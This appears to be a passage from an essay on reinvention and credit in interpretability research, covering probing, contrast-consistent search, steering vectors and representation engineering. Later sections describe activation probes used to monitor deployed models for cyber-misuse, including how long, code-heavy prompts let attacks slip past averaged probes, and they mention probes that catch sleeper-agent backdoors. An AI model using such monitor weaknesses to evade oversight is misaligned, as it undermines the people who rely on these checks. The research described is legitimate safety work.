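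Suppose a university group describes a method in 2018 and tests it on a network with a thousand neurons. Six years later, a company gives the method a new name and shows for the first time that it works on a commercial chatbot. The company has made a real contribution, because methods that succeed on small networks often fail on large ones, and nobody could have known in 2018 whether this one would.

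The company's defenders might quote the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who said in 1916 that everything important has "been said before by somebody who did not discover it". Molinsky, in *Quotations in Context* (2023), goes back to the original speech, where Whitehead was talking about logicians who had come very near to an important idea, the logical variable, without grasping its precise application. The remark would fit the university group if its paper had contained only a hint of the method. If the group wrote the method out in full and lacked only the computers to run it at a larger scale, the group discovered the method and the company showed that it scales.

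Even if the company acted in good faith, the new name does harm of its own because it hides the 2018 paper from anyone searching. There can be good reasons to drop an old name, for instance if it was misleading, but the company could still avoid most of the harm by mentioning the old name once near the beginning.

### Casper's complaint

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, wrote on the Alignment Forum that his own community, people working on interpretability for AI safety, had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. Most of these researchers worked in a few places and knew each other personally. Casper had often heard them advise junior researchers to start on projects and not spend much time reading, and had heard them refer a little scornfully to everyone else's work as "traditional interpretability". He thanked Chris Olah and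 Neel Nanda, among others, for discussion and comments.

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey Casper co-wrote, reviewed more than 300 works, mostly on methods for explaining the internal parts of networks. By Casper's count, one of its 21 content subsections was about circuits, and work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four.

The count depends on how Casper and his co-authors divided up the field. It is decent evidence that the community concentrated on a few topics, but weaker evidence of reinvention. If safety researchers had been repeating everybody else's work under new names, their papers should have appeared in many more of the survey's subsections.

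Casper relied on examples of reinvention. Some concerned particular methods and ideas, including contrast-consistent search, superposition and causal scrubbing. The most ambitious example concerned circuit analysis as a whole, which Casper compared to the automatic writing of computer programs.

Casper divided circuit analysis into two steps that researchers repeat. They come up with a hypothesis about what a network is computing, then test it. He thought the testing might be manageable and the hypotheses were the hard part, because a mechanistic hypothesis is in effect a program. For example, somebody had to think of the short program that induction heads follow, "find the last place this word occurred and predict what came next".

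Computer scientists have worked for decades on getting machines to write programs, either to meet a specification (program synthesis) or by inferring them from examples of inputs and outputs (program induction). Casper argued that anyone who explains a network from its task or its behaviour is doing one of these. Explaining a network from its structure is very like translating between programming languages, with the network as the source text.

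These fields already had textbooks, which described the problems as very hard and the solutions as scaling poorly. Even translating between Python and Java was only partly automatic and needed many hand-written rules. Language models had had limited success at it when Casper was writing, though that is no longer a good guide to what they can do. He also argued that translating a network's weights should be harder, because Python and Java are both readable and weights aren't.

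Casper thought circuit researchers had avoided the difficulty by choosing processes so simple that a person could guess the program. He doubted that this would lead anywhere, because there is no need to train a neural network for a task that a person can easily program. Nobody would expect to advance program synthesis by having people solve its toy problems by hand, and he saw no reason to expect it in interpretability. He concluded that researchers would have to automate the writing of hypotheses, and that they could begin with existing work. Others had already extracted decision trees from networks, distilled networks into short programs, and translated them into symbolic graphs meant to follow the network's actual mechanism. Casper thought some of this work was ahead of the safety community on the community's own goals, though he conceded that it had not scaled to many practical problems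 either.

The comparison is useful, but it fails the first two tests for rediscovery. A program synthesiser can return any program that gives the right answers. To add the numbers from 1 to 100, it could add them one by one or compute 100 × 101 / 2. A circuit researcher wants to know which method the network uses. The starting point also differs, since a synthesiser usually works from a specification and has no trained network to explain. Translation is closer because it begins with a structure, and the symbolic graphs are closer still. The complaint that safety researchers hadn't read relevant work is stronger there. Circuits researchers had already compared a network to a compiled program by early 2021, so Casper mainly added the warning that other people had tried to automate this kind of work and found it very hard.

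### The replies

Several commenters were grateful. One saw the same insularity in safety research on learning human values, and another had just begun reading the wider literature and found the references timely. A commenter who thought the forum's knowledge of causality went no further than a 2008 textbook said it is hard to improve on a field you don't know.

Another reader asked that commenter where exactly academics had already covered finite factored sets, an approach to causality popular on the forum. The commenter answered that they hadn't. The two groups had different theories but were trying to answer the same question. Sharing a question is a good reason to read each other's papers, but it doesn't mean that one group has repeated the other's results.

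A critic of the program-synthesis example made a similar objection. The critic wrote that it might be worth telling circuit researchers to pay more attention to those fields, but that calling this "reinventing" or "renaming" was "far too strong". The critic also defended toy problems, which have often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper did not object to that in principle, but replied that toy work should at some point produce tools that compete with other methods, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits. In a May interview on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, he said the field needed a mix of basic science and engineering, and that the safety community had the balance wrong.

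Casper had also described detecting deception as almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour planted by tampering with a model's training data. One commenter called this a big stretch. A trojan makes a model behave very differently when a particular cue appears. Deception is less clearly defined, because whether something counts as deceptive depends partly on how the model reasoned, and the model's behaviour may not change much. If the commenter is right, a detector that catches every trojan could still miss deception.

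The most hostile reply came from a commenter who had strongly downvoted the post because they thought reframing and reinventing were valuable, and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the argument for them. When Casper asked for the strong version, the commenter linked to a post defending reframing. Casper didn't think it justified redundant work done in isolation, and still believed the new terms had caused confusion in these cases.

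At least one example supports the commenter. Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" partly to get sceptical colleagues to take a second look, and a more familiar name might not have worked.

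## Probing

One of the papers Casper accused of reinvention was about probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. Both communities use probes heavily, and the basic method can be written in one line of algebra, so his accusation is easier to check for probes than for circuit analysis.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true sentences from false ones. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled sentences and saves one layer's activation h for each, along with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe then computes

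p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a direction, b is a fixed number, and the sigmoid function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher fits the probe by logistic regression, choosing the w and b that minimize the average loss, which is −log p for a true sentence and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used in the fitting.

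There is a quicker way to get a direction, which is to subtract the average activation of the false sentences from the average of the true ones. The two methods can disagree badly. Imagine a layer with two neurons, where the first responds to truth and length together and the second to length alone:

| Sentence | Activation h | Difference of means, (2, 0)·h | Logistic regression, (1, −1)·h |
|---|---|---|---|
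| True, long | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, short | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, long | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, short | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). If positive scores count as "true", this direction classifies only two of the four sentences correctly, because it follows the first neuron, which length affects more than truth does. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels out length by subtracting the second neuron from the first, and classifies all four correctly. With w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the probe gives the true sentences a probability of 0.73, and with w = (3, −3) it gives them 0.95. When a line separates the classes perfectly, larger weights always improve the fit, so researchers stop the fitting at some point or add a penalty for large weights.

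Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to the activation of the long false sentence produces exactly the activation of the long true one. No multiple of (1, −1) would do this, so people who want to change a model's behaviour often prefer the difference of means.

### What linguists found out about probes

By 2015 researchers were using linear classifiers to read gender, tense and parts of speech from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), three groups independently extended this to the intermediate layers of deep networks in 2016. Groups led by Allyson Ettinger and Xing Shi worked in NLP, while Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio worked in computer vision. Other early papers called probing "diagnostic classification" or "auxiliary prediction tasks", so researchers had to search for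 several terms, even within the linguistics literature.

In 2018 the NLP researchers Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes could label parts of speech almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. Hewitt and Liang found the same with ELMo, a language model. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer got 96.6% of the labels right, and a probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors got 96.3%. Someone who saw only the first number might have concluded that ELMo's layers had learned a good deal of grammar.

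The likely explanation is that most words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a probe can identify the word "pizza" from the activation, it can memorise that "pizza" is a noun, even if the network doesn't represent nouns.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can do by memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in roughly the proportions of real text, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Pizza", for example, might be tagged as a past-tense verb throughout. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

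A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with an extra layer of 1,000 neurons, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the extra layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help. The flexible probe also made mistakes such as tagging "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe itself was combining "is a name" with "ends in s".

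The linear probe's selectivity also distinguished ELMo's second layer (31.4) from the untrained network (20.6), although its accuracy on the two was nearly the same.

Control tasks also have critics within NLP. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, since a network that tracks which word it is reading already supplies part of the solution. The objection is fair, and it makes selectivity more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as a pass mark.

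Even a very selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues published a method called amnesic probing. It removes from the activations whatever a probe could use to read a property, then runs the rest of the network and checks whether its predictions change. Saphra and Wiegreffe regard sparse autoencoders as probes trained without labels, so they see recent calls to test these autoencoders causally as an echo of this work.

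In 2022, Yonatan Belinkov reviewed the field in "Probing Classifiers: Promises, Shortcomings, and Advances", a thirteen-page article in *Computational Linguistics*. After that, a newcomer could find the main warnings about probing in an afternoon by searching for "probing classifiers".

### Contrast-consistent search

At the end of 2022, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues) introduced the method Casper complained about. Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model "knows" even when its output is false and no human can supply the right answer, so they couldn't rely on labels. Instead, they used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

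Contrast-consistent search starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researchers write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the model's activation for both versions. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. An ordinary linear probe then gives p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" version is. The researchers choose w and b to minimise the average over all questions of

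[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything and have zero loss, so the second term lowers the loss when one of the probabilities is close to zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss separates the answers into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

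Across ten datasets and the five models included in the average, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers put a string of absurd answers before the questions, the accuracy of one model's own output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers acknowledged that putting correct answers first had a similar effect, so the odd format may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

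Casper thought the approach was promising and described his objections as nitpicks. The paper called its classifier a probe but didn't engage with the probing literature, although others had trained probes without ordinary labels by 2021. Casper would have called the method "contrastive probing", and "self-supervised" instead of "unsupervised", because it needs pairs of true and false statements.

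He was right about the references. The paper does not cite Alain and Bengio, Hewitt and Liang, Belinkov's review, or any other probing study. All four authors were at universities and they thank anonymous reviewers, so publishing without review doesn't explain the omission. Jacob Steinhardt's group belongs on the mechanistic side, but another author, Dan Klein, was a long-established NLP researcher, so the divide between communities doesn't neatly explain it either. Perhaps the authors thought probes too familiar to need a citation, which would have been reasonable for readers at an ACL conference but less so for readers from AI safety.

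Contrast-consistent search has a mixed result on the first of the four tests. It reads the activation with the same formula as the old linear probe, but its loss is different and will generally produce a different w from the same data. The objects match, since linguists had been probing language models for six years, though mostly for grammar rather than truth. The earlier work was easy to find, and Burns and colleagues didn't acknowledge it. This makes contrast-consistent search an adaptation with a credit gap. Burns and colleagues deserve credit for the loss but should have included a sentence or two crediting earlier researchers for the probe.

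Control tasks would have been little help to Burns and colleagues, because their method has no labels to memorise, but the broader warning that a probe's success doesn't show what it has found applies directly. They did ask in what sense their direction represented truth, and showed that a probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, but this doesn't settle the question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the final "Yes" or "No", and leaves the probe to find the next most prominent one. Research from 2023 had shown that this next difference needn't be knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and *Cluster-norm* both cite Alain and Bengio for the linear probe, so people working on the method had connected it to earlier probing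 within about a year.

### Greenblatt's comparison and Andreas's joke

The 2023 paper on representation engineering, whose omission caused the refusal dispute, drew a similar complaint from inside the safety community. It includes a method for "reading" concepts such as honesty from activations. After the blogger Scott Alexander praised the results, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* that the natural comparison was with a plain linear classifier, "an extremely well known technique". As far as he could tell, a linear classifier did just as well in the paper's own comparison. But he was unsure exactly what the experiment compared, and he thought a single experiment was weak evidence anyway.

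Greenblatt still thought the paper useful because it presented one method that both reads a concept and changes the model's behaviour. A classifier trained in the usual way seemed worse at changing behaviour. The paper also showed, in more cases than Burns and colleagues had, that researchers can do without labels. He didn't think going without labels saved much work, since someone must still build a dataset in which the wanted concept is the main thing that varies.

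For reading alone, the case comes close to passing the first three tests for rediscovery. The final score is the same kind of weighted sum, the object is a language model's activations, and nobody in the field could have missed linear classifiers. But the paper finds its direction differently, from the main axis of variation, and its authors can't have been unaware of linear probes if they compared their method with one. "Renaming" with some adaptation describes it better than "rediscovery". Belinkov's complaint on Twitter, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, was about the fourth test. He called the work important but said it failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics.

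They also reprint a remark that Jacob Andreas posted in 2023, that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". People have quoted it as evidence against the mechanistic community, but Andreas named no paper, so the four tests can't be applied, and his "we" included himself. The remark does suggest that an experienced NLP researcher had seen probing reinvented several times.

### From diagnosis to monitoring

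Anthropic used the usual term, "probes", when it published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* in 2024. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a particular cue appears. People who build monitors still refer to the post, and *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites it.

Since then, companies have started using probes to watch deployed models for misuse. Probes are cheaper than having a second language model read every conversation, which can double the bill, because they reuse activations the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's simplest baseline scores every token (a word or piece of a word) with a linear probe and averages the scores. It missed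 14% of short attacks. When the attack was buried in a very long prompt full of computer code, it missed 99%, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones in the average.

Kramár and colleagues therefore took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest. The probe they selected missed 3% of the long attacks. Its overall error was close to that of a Gemini model asked to judge the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the least certain 8% of cases on to Gemini gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Google now runs misuse probes in Gemini based on these findings. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the probes don't stop a determined attacker who adapts to them.

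Ten months later, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared the published designs. Anthropic's probe is linear with a running average, while Google's and OpenAI's add a small network and an attention step. Alfano and Stein's team, at the company Reflection AI, built a probe with about 350,000 parameters and a memory updated at each token. They trained it on over a million labelled pieces of conversation. With the alarm set to go off in at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. It also flagged 21% of the harmless pieces inside harmful conversations, although many of these looked harmful on inspection and may have been mislabelled.

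Neither company's paper cites Hewitt and Liang, Belinkov's review or amnesic probing. Kramár and colleagues do cite a lot of older work, including NLP papers from 2011 and 2014 that they credit with a text-classification trick. They say that Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes, but don't mention the two NLP groups that did so in the same year. This may be the Matthew effect, since Bengio is one of the most famous people in AI, or it may be because Alain and Bengio's paper was more general. The earliest probing study that Alfano and colleagues cite is from 2025. Their readers all know what a probe is by now, so the lack of a citation for the basic idea looks like Merton's obliteration by incorporation.

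These monitors adapt earlier probes. The linear ones perform the same operation as the 2016 probes, and the others extend it, but they are applied to a commercial model under attack. Nobody could have known from part-of-speech tagging experiments whether probes would work on million-token prompts.

The missing control methods probably matter less here than they would in a scientific paper. Hewitt and Liang worried that a flexible probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network had learned. A company that wants to stop cyberattacks doesn't need to know which of the two learned the task, and Alfano and colleagues chose a flexible probe because it was more accurate. A probe that has memorised suspicious words would be a problem for the company. Google DeepMind tested for this with harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as questions about how a famous breach happened,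 and the selected probe flagged 6.7% of them. This test serves much of the purpose of a control task, though it isn't called one.

It would matter more if a lab claimed that a probe shows what a model believes or intends, because that claim would again raise the question of whether the information comes from the model or the probe. Researchers who make claims about models' internals have begun to apply the linguists' answer. Barez and colleagues teach control tasks and selectivity in their 2026 review of interpretability for AI safety. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states worked more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. Following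 Hewitt and Liang, the paper also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes beat their controls.

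## Steering and representation engineering

A probe reads a property from a model's activations and leaves them as they are. Steering uses the same kind of direction to change what the model writes. While the model runs, a researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the rest of the network continue from there. Researchers call v the steering vector, and the number α sets how hard it pushes. The weights stay the same, so setting α to zero switches the effect off.

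Almost everyone who steers language models performs this addition. The methods differ mainly in where v comes from, and that difference mattered in two disputes about credit in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, who later complained about the refusal post, was a critic in the first dispute and had co-written the paper criticized in the second.

### Where the vector comes from

*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes the Plug and Play Language Model, published by Dathathri and colleagues in 2020, as an early antecedent of steering. The method uses a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment, and shifts the activations in a direction that raises the classifier's probability for that attribute. In simplified form, the shift is v = ∇ log p, where p is that probability and ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction in which log p rises fastest.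 The method recomputes v as the text grows. If the classifier were a linear probe on the same layer, with p = σ(w·h + b), the gradient would be (1 − p)w, so the shift would follow the probe's own direction and shrink as p approached 1.

Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for a vector that would make a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, write a particular sentence, such as "I love dogs". They started with a random vector, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector by gradient descent until adding it produced the sentence. This recovered the chosen sentences almost perfectly, but each one needed a new search. They could also change a sentence's sentiment by adding and subtracting the vectors they had found. Hernandez and colleagues (2023) used learned vectors to edit the facts a model states.

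Alex Turner and several collaborators did not use the search in their May 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. They ran a larger GPT-2 on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. In a toy layer with two neurons, if "Love" gives (3, 1) and "Hate" gives (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). With α = 5, adding αv to an activation of (4, 4) gives (14, −1). In the real model, the vectors have 1,600 entries and α is typically between 3 and 15. The researchers choose α and the layer by trying many combinations.

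GPT-2 completed "I hate you because" with an insult before steering and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" afterwards. Turner's team disclosed that it had picked this example from 30 attempts, and most of its other examples from three attempts each. The team also reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked badly, and that it couldn't find a vector that made the model speak French after an hour of trying.

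Li and colleagues, working independently in 2023, tried to make models answer more truthfully. They trained probes to find attention heads whose activations differed between true and false statements, then shifted those activations towards the true side at every new word. Turner and colleagues point out that this method needs dozens to hundreds of labelled examples, while theirs can work with two prompts.

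In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed another source for v. They showed the model many texts, asked it how much of some concept each text contained, and recorded the activation at the last word of the question. They then computed the first principal component of the differences between pairs of activations, which is the axis along which those differences vary most.

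Taking the first principal component of the activation differences works even if nobody knows which text in each pair contains more of the concept. If four differences are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), their average is zero, so averaging finds no direction, but their first principal component is (1, 0). Researchers still have to find out which end of this axis corresponds to more of the concept. Using unlabelled data, Zou and colleagues raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

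### Queens, smiles and fine-tuned weights

Researchers were treating concepts as vectors to add and subtract well before steering vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe see a clear influence of such analogies on later steering vectors.

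Researchers soon did something similar with image generators. White (2016), building on work by Larsen and colleagues, averaged the internal vectors of smiling faces and subtracted the average for unsmiling ones. Adding the difference to another face's vector made that face smile. It could also make the face look less masculine, because women in the photo collection smiled more often than men. White corrected for this by balancing the groups before averaging.

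The same problem arises in language models when concepts occur together. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, a LessWrong post, mentions that Zou and colleagues found that steering a model toward happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Turner's team described White's problem with the smile vector in an appendix to its forum post, so readers of the appendix had a warning.

Ilharco, Schmidt and colleagues applied the arithmetic to weights in December 2022 and called the method task arithmetic. They fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and then added the difference to a model's weights to give it the skill, or subtracted it to take the skill away. The edited weights are θ′ = θ + α(θ_new − θ_old), where θ is all the model's weights and α is positive to add the skill and negative to remove it.

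The table lists these works in order and shows which of them are mentioned in the two best-known steering papers of 2023. The first paper grew out of the forum post, and it can cite the second because it was later revised.

| Date | Work | Source of the vector | In Turner and colleagues? | In the related-work section of Zou and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Mikolov and colleagues | Differences between word vectors | Yes | Yes |
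| 2015–16 | Larsen, White and others, image generators | Differences between averages over images | Yes | Yes, but other papers |
| 2020 | Dathathri and colleagues | Gradient of a classifier | Yes | No |
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Gradient search for each sentence | Yes | No |
| December 2022 | Ilharco, Schmidt and colleagues | Differences between weights | Yes | No |
| 2023 | Hernandez and colleagues | Learned vectors for facts | Yes | Yes |
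| May 2023 | Turner's forum post | Difference between two prompts | (own work) | Yes |
| 2023 | Li and colleagues | Shifts on heads chosen by probes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Principal component of differences | Yes | (own work) |

### The argument under Turner's post

Turner and coauthors wrote near the top of their post that others had already steered language models by adding vectors to activations, but that they were the first to do it without using machine optimisation to find the vectors. They compared their method with earlier work in an appendix and named Subramani's as the closest.

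Hendrycks asked in the comments whether posts like this could have more thorough related-work sections. He wrote that empirical papers usually discuss ten or more works. He had looked for task arithmetic, assumed it was missing, and found a sentence about it in a footnote only after many minutes. Turner replied that the team had moved the discussion of related work out of the body of an earlier draft so readers would reach the results faster. The team then gathered the scattered references into the appendix and added a paragraph on task arithmetic.

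Oliver Habryka, a moderator, pointed out that the section already cited about ten works. Another commenter worked out that a formatting break had made the section appear to end early, so Hendrycks had seen only two of them. Hendrycks agreed that he had misread it. Turner later counted 14 papers cited in the appendix.

Hendrycks still thought the comparison with task arithmetic was inadequate. If the main difference was that one method changed activations and the other changed weights, he wanted the authors to explain why this mattered, and preferably to test it. One commenter answered that task arithmetic requires extensive training on a lot of data, while Turner's method only runs the model on a tiny amount of text. Hendrycks asked whether Turner's method also worked less well. The commenter agreed that a reviewer could reasonably request a direct test, for instance on making models less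 toxic.

Hendrycks and the commenter also argued about priority. The commenter said that hobbyists had been adding and subtracting the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, since October 2022, two months before the paper on task arithmetic. Hendrycks replied that people normally go by the date a full-length paper first appears, and warned that otherwise everybody would rush out snippets before doing careful work. A year later, he made much the same argument about the refusal post. Both that post and Turner's included a ready-made citation.

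Hendrycks also questioned how well the forum noticed relevant progress elsewhere. One admirer had called Turner's result the most impressive concrete achievement in AI alignment they had seen, but Hendrycks said that academics with no particular interest in existential risk had published a similar idea months earlier.

Several people thought Hendrycks was holding a forum to the standards of a journal. One suggested that posting on LessWrong was more like submitting a paper than publishing one, so a comment about a missing reference served as the review. Another compared the post with one of Hendrycks's own papers, whose related-work section gave most references half a sentence. Hendrycks answered that closely related work needs more discussion than distant work, and that he mostly worked on topics with little closely related work.

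Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt then joined the discussion as jsteinhardt. He couldn't tell whether the method was essentially the same as task arithmetic, and assumed it was. He worried that Hendrycks had been alone in raising the issue and was getting nitpicked for it, and he thought other experts had given up. Steinhardt had written some time earlier that forum posts on AI rarely cite related work. When a post looked familiar, he couldn't tell whether its author had something new to add, wanted to explain an old idea better, or was unknowingly reinventing it, so he usually stopped reading. Turner replied that the method was very different from task arithmetic, offered a clearer paragraph about the two, and said the appendix had been written with this criticism in mind.

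In a longer reply, Steinhardt called the post more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong, but thought it most accurate to say that Turner had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a new use. He considered work on vision models the closest precedent. He thought it made little difference whether researchers learned a direction or averaged examples, whether they changed activations or weights, or whether the model handled images or text. He was concerned that the post could mislead readers by describing activation additions as "a new way of interacting with LLMs". Turner thanked him and expected the comment to improve both the post and the planned paper.

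### How similar were the methods?

Steinhardt compared simple averaging to a single step of gradient descent, and the comparison is exact for a logistic probe that starts from w = 0 and b = 0 and is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Every example starts with a probability of 0.5, so the first step changes w by a scaled difference of means, η(μ₊ − μ₋)/4, where η is the step size and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the positive and negative examples. Further steps can turn w in another direction, as happened with the four true and false sentences in the section on probing. Subramani's search is less similar to averaging, because it is optimized for a particular output and its gradient runs back through the rest of the network.

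Changing activations can also amount to changing weights. In a simple stack of layers, adding αv to the activation h makes the next layer compute W(h + αv) + b, which equals Wh + (b + αWv). Adding the same vector at every position in the text is therefore equivalent to changing that layer's offset b. Task arithmetic and Turner's method are related, but neither is a special case of the other. Task arithmetic also changes W, so it shifts the activation by a different amount for each input, and Turner's method adds different vectors at different positions.

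Turner's best reason for treating the methods as different was that they provide different evidence. If a search through a space of hundreds of dimensions finds a vector that produces "I love dogs", that shows only that such a vector exists. Nobody tuned the difference between "Love" and "Hate" to affect the output, so when adding it makes the text more loving, the result is evidence of how the model already represents the two words. Hewitt and Liang had much the same worry about flexible probes.

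By the four tests, the post was an adaptation. Adding a vector to a model's activations was an old idea, and so was finding the vector by subtracting examples, but nobody had yet shown that one pair of prompts could steer a language model without any training. Its authors described the closest earlier work fairly, but they put the description in an appendix to a post full of entertaining examples, and elsewhere in the post they advertised the method as brand new. Even Steinhardt, who read the post critically, supposed that somebody working on controllable text generation must have tried modifying activations but wasn't sure. Dathathri and colleagues had tried it, and Turner's appendix discusses their work.

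The paper gives this history more prominence. Its introduction says that Subramani and Hernandez pioneered activation engineering, and a table sorts earlier methods by whether they change weights or activations, the distinction Hendrycks and Steinhardt had asked about. Turner and colleagues also tested their method against several others on toxicity and sentiment. The thread may have prompted these changes, as a peer review would, though the authors might have made them for a paper anyway.

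### Belinkov's complaint

*Representation Engineering*, which listed Hendrycks as its last author, appeared five months after the thread. Yonatan Belinkov faulted the paper for not engaging with about five years of research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that research included direct precedents and better baselines, the simpler methods that researchers compare new ones against.

In their related-work section, Zou and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio's probes, Belinkov's own review, amnesic probing and several methods for erasing concepts from activations. They also credit Turner's series of posts and Li's work on truthfulness. It is unclear whether all these references were there when Belinkov wrote. But they cite his review only to explain what a probe is, and they leave out Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as well as Dathathri's and Subramani's steering methods. Belinkov seems to have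 been right that the paper does not "engage" with earlier work.

The paper's introduction supports him more strongly. It contrasts two views from neuroscience: one explains thinking through connections between individual neurons, the other through patterns across whole populations. Zou and colleagues adopt the second and write that it "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But linguists had been studying patterns across whole layers since at least 2016, using probes and measures of similarity between networks' representations. A few paragraphs later, the paper lists word vectors and directions in image models as earlier findings, which are hard to reconcile with the claim.

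The authors don't appear to have answered Belinkov in public, but Zou did reply to a LessWrong commenter who described the paper's reading method as regular probe training on paired examples with a slightly fancier loss. Zou accepted that probes were one technique within representation reading, itself part of representation engineering. But the paper's own method often needed no labels, and Zou said ordinary probes often generalised badly and failed to control the model.

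Zou's point about control is plausible, since a direction that separates two groups well can still steer a model poorly. Ryan Greenblatt, who had called the part about reading representations well known, also wrote in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* that the method would probably need less data for control than earlier ones. For steering, *Representation Engineering* adapted existing methods and tested them on an unusually wide range of concepts, including honesty, fairness and power-seeking.

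"Representation Engineering" also renamed earlier methods. Zou's answer treats probing, a method from 2016, as a branch of a field named in 2023. People who learn the subject under the new name may think it began with the 2023 paper, even if the only method they use from it is a linear probe.

The missing references in this dispute are easier to explain by what people in each community read than by companies ignoring academics. Many of the paper's 21 authors came from AI safety, and the neglected work was mostly in NLP. They worked at the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit), seven universities and EleutherAI, and none gave a frontier lab as an affiliation. They wrote an ordinary paper with a related-work section.

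Turner's post also came from outside the companies, funded by a charity that supports work on long-term risks. By the time of the revised paper, Turner was at DeepMind and another author, Monte MacDiarmid, was at Anthropic, so the labs acquired some of this research by hiring the people who did it.

### Whom later papers credit

Most people who work on steering entered the field after these arguments. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and noted that over 100 had come out within a year. They name Turner's and Li's methods as the "initial work" on activation steering. This is defensible, since they are describing methods that use differences between activations, but readers won't learn from this account that Subramani had steered a language model a year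 earlier.

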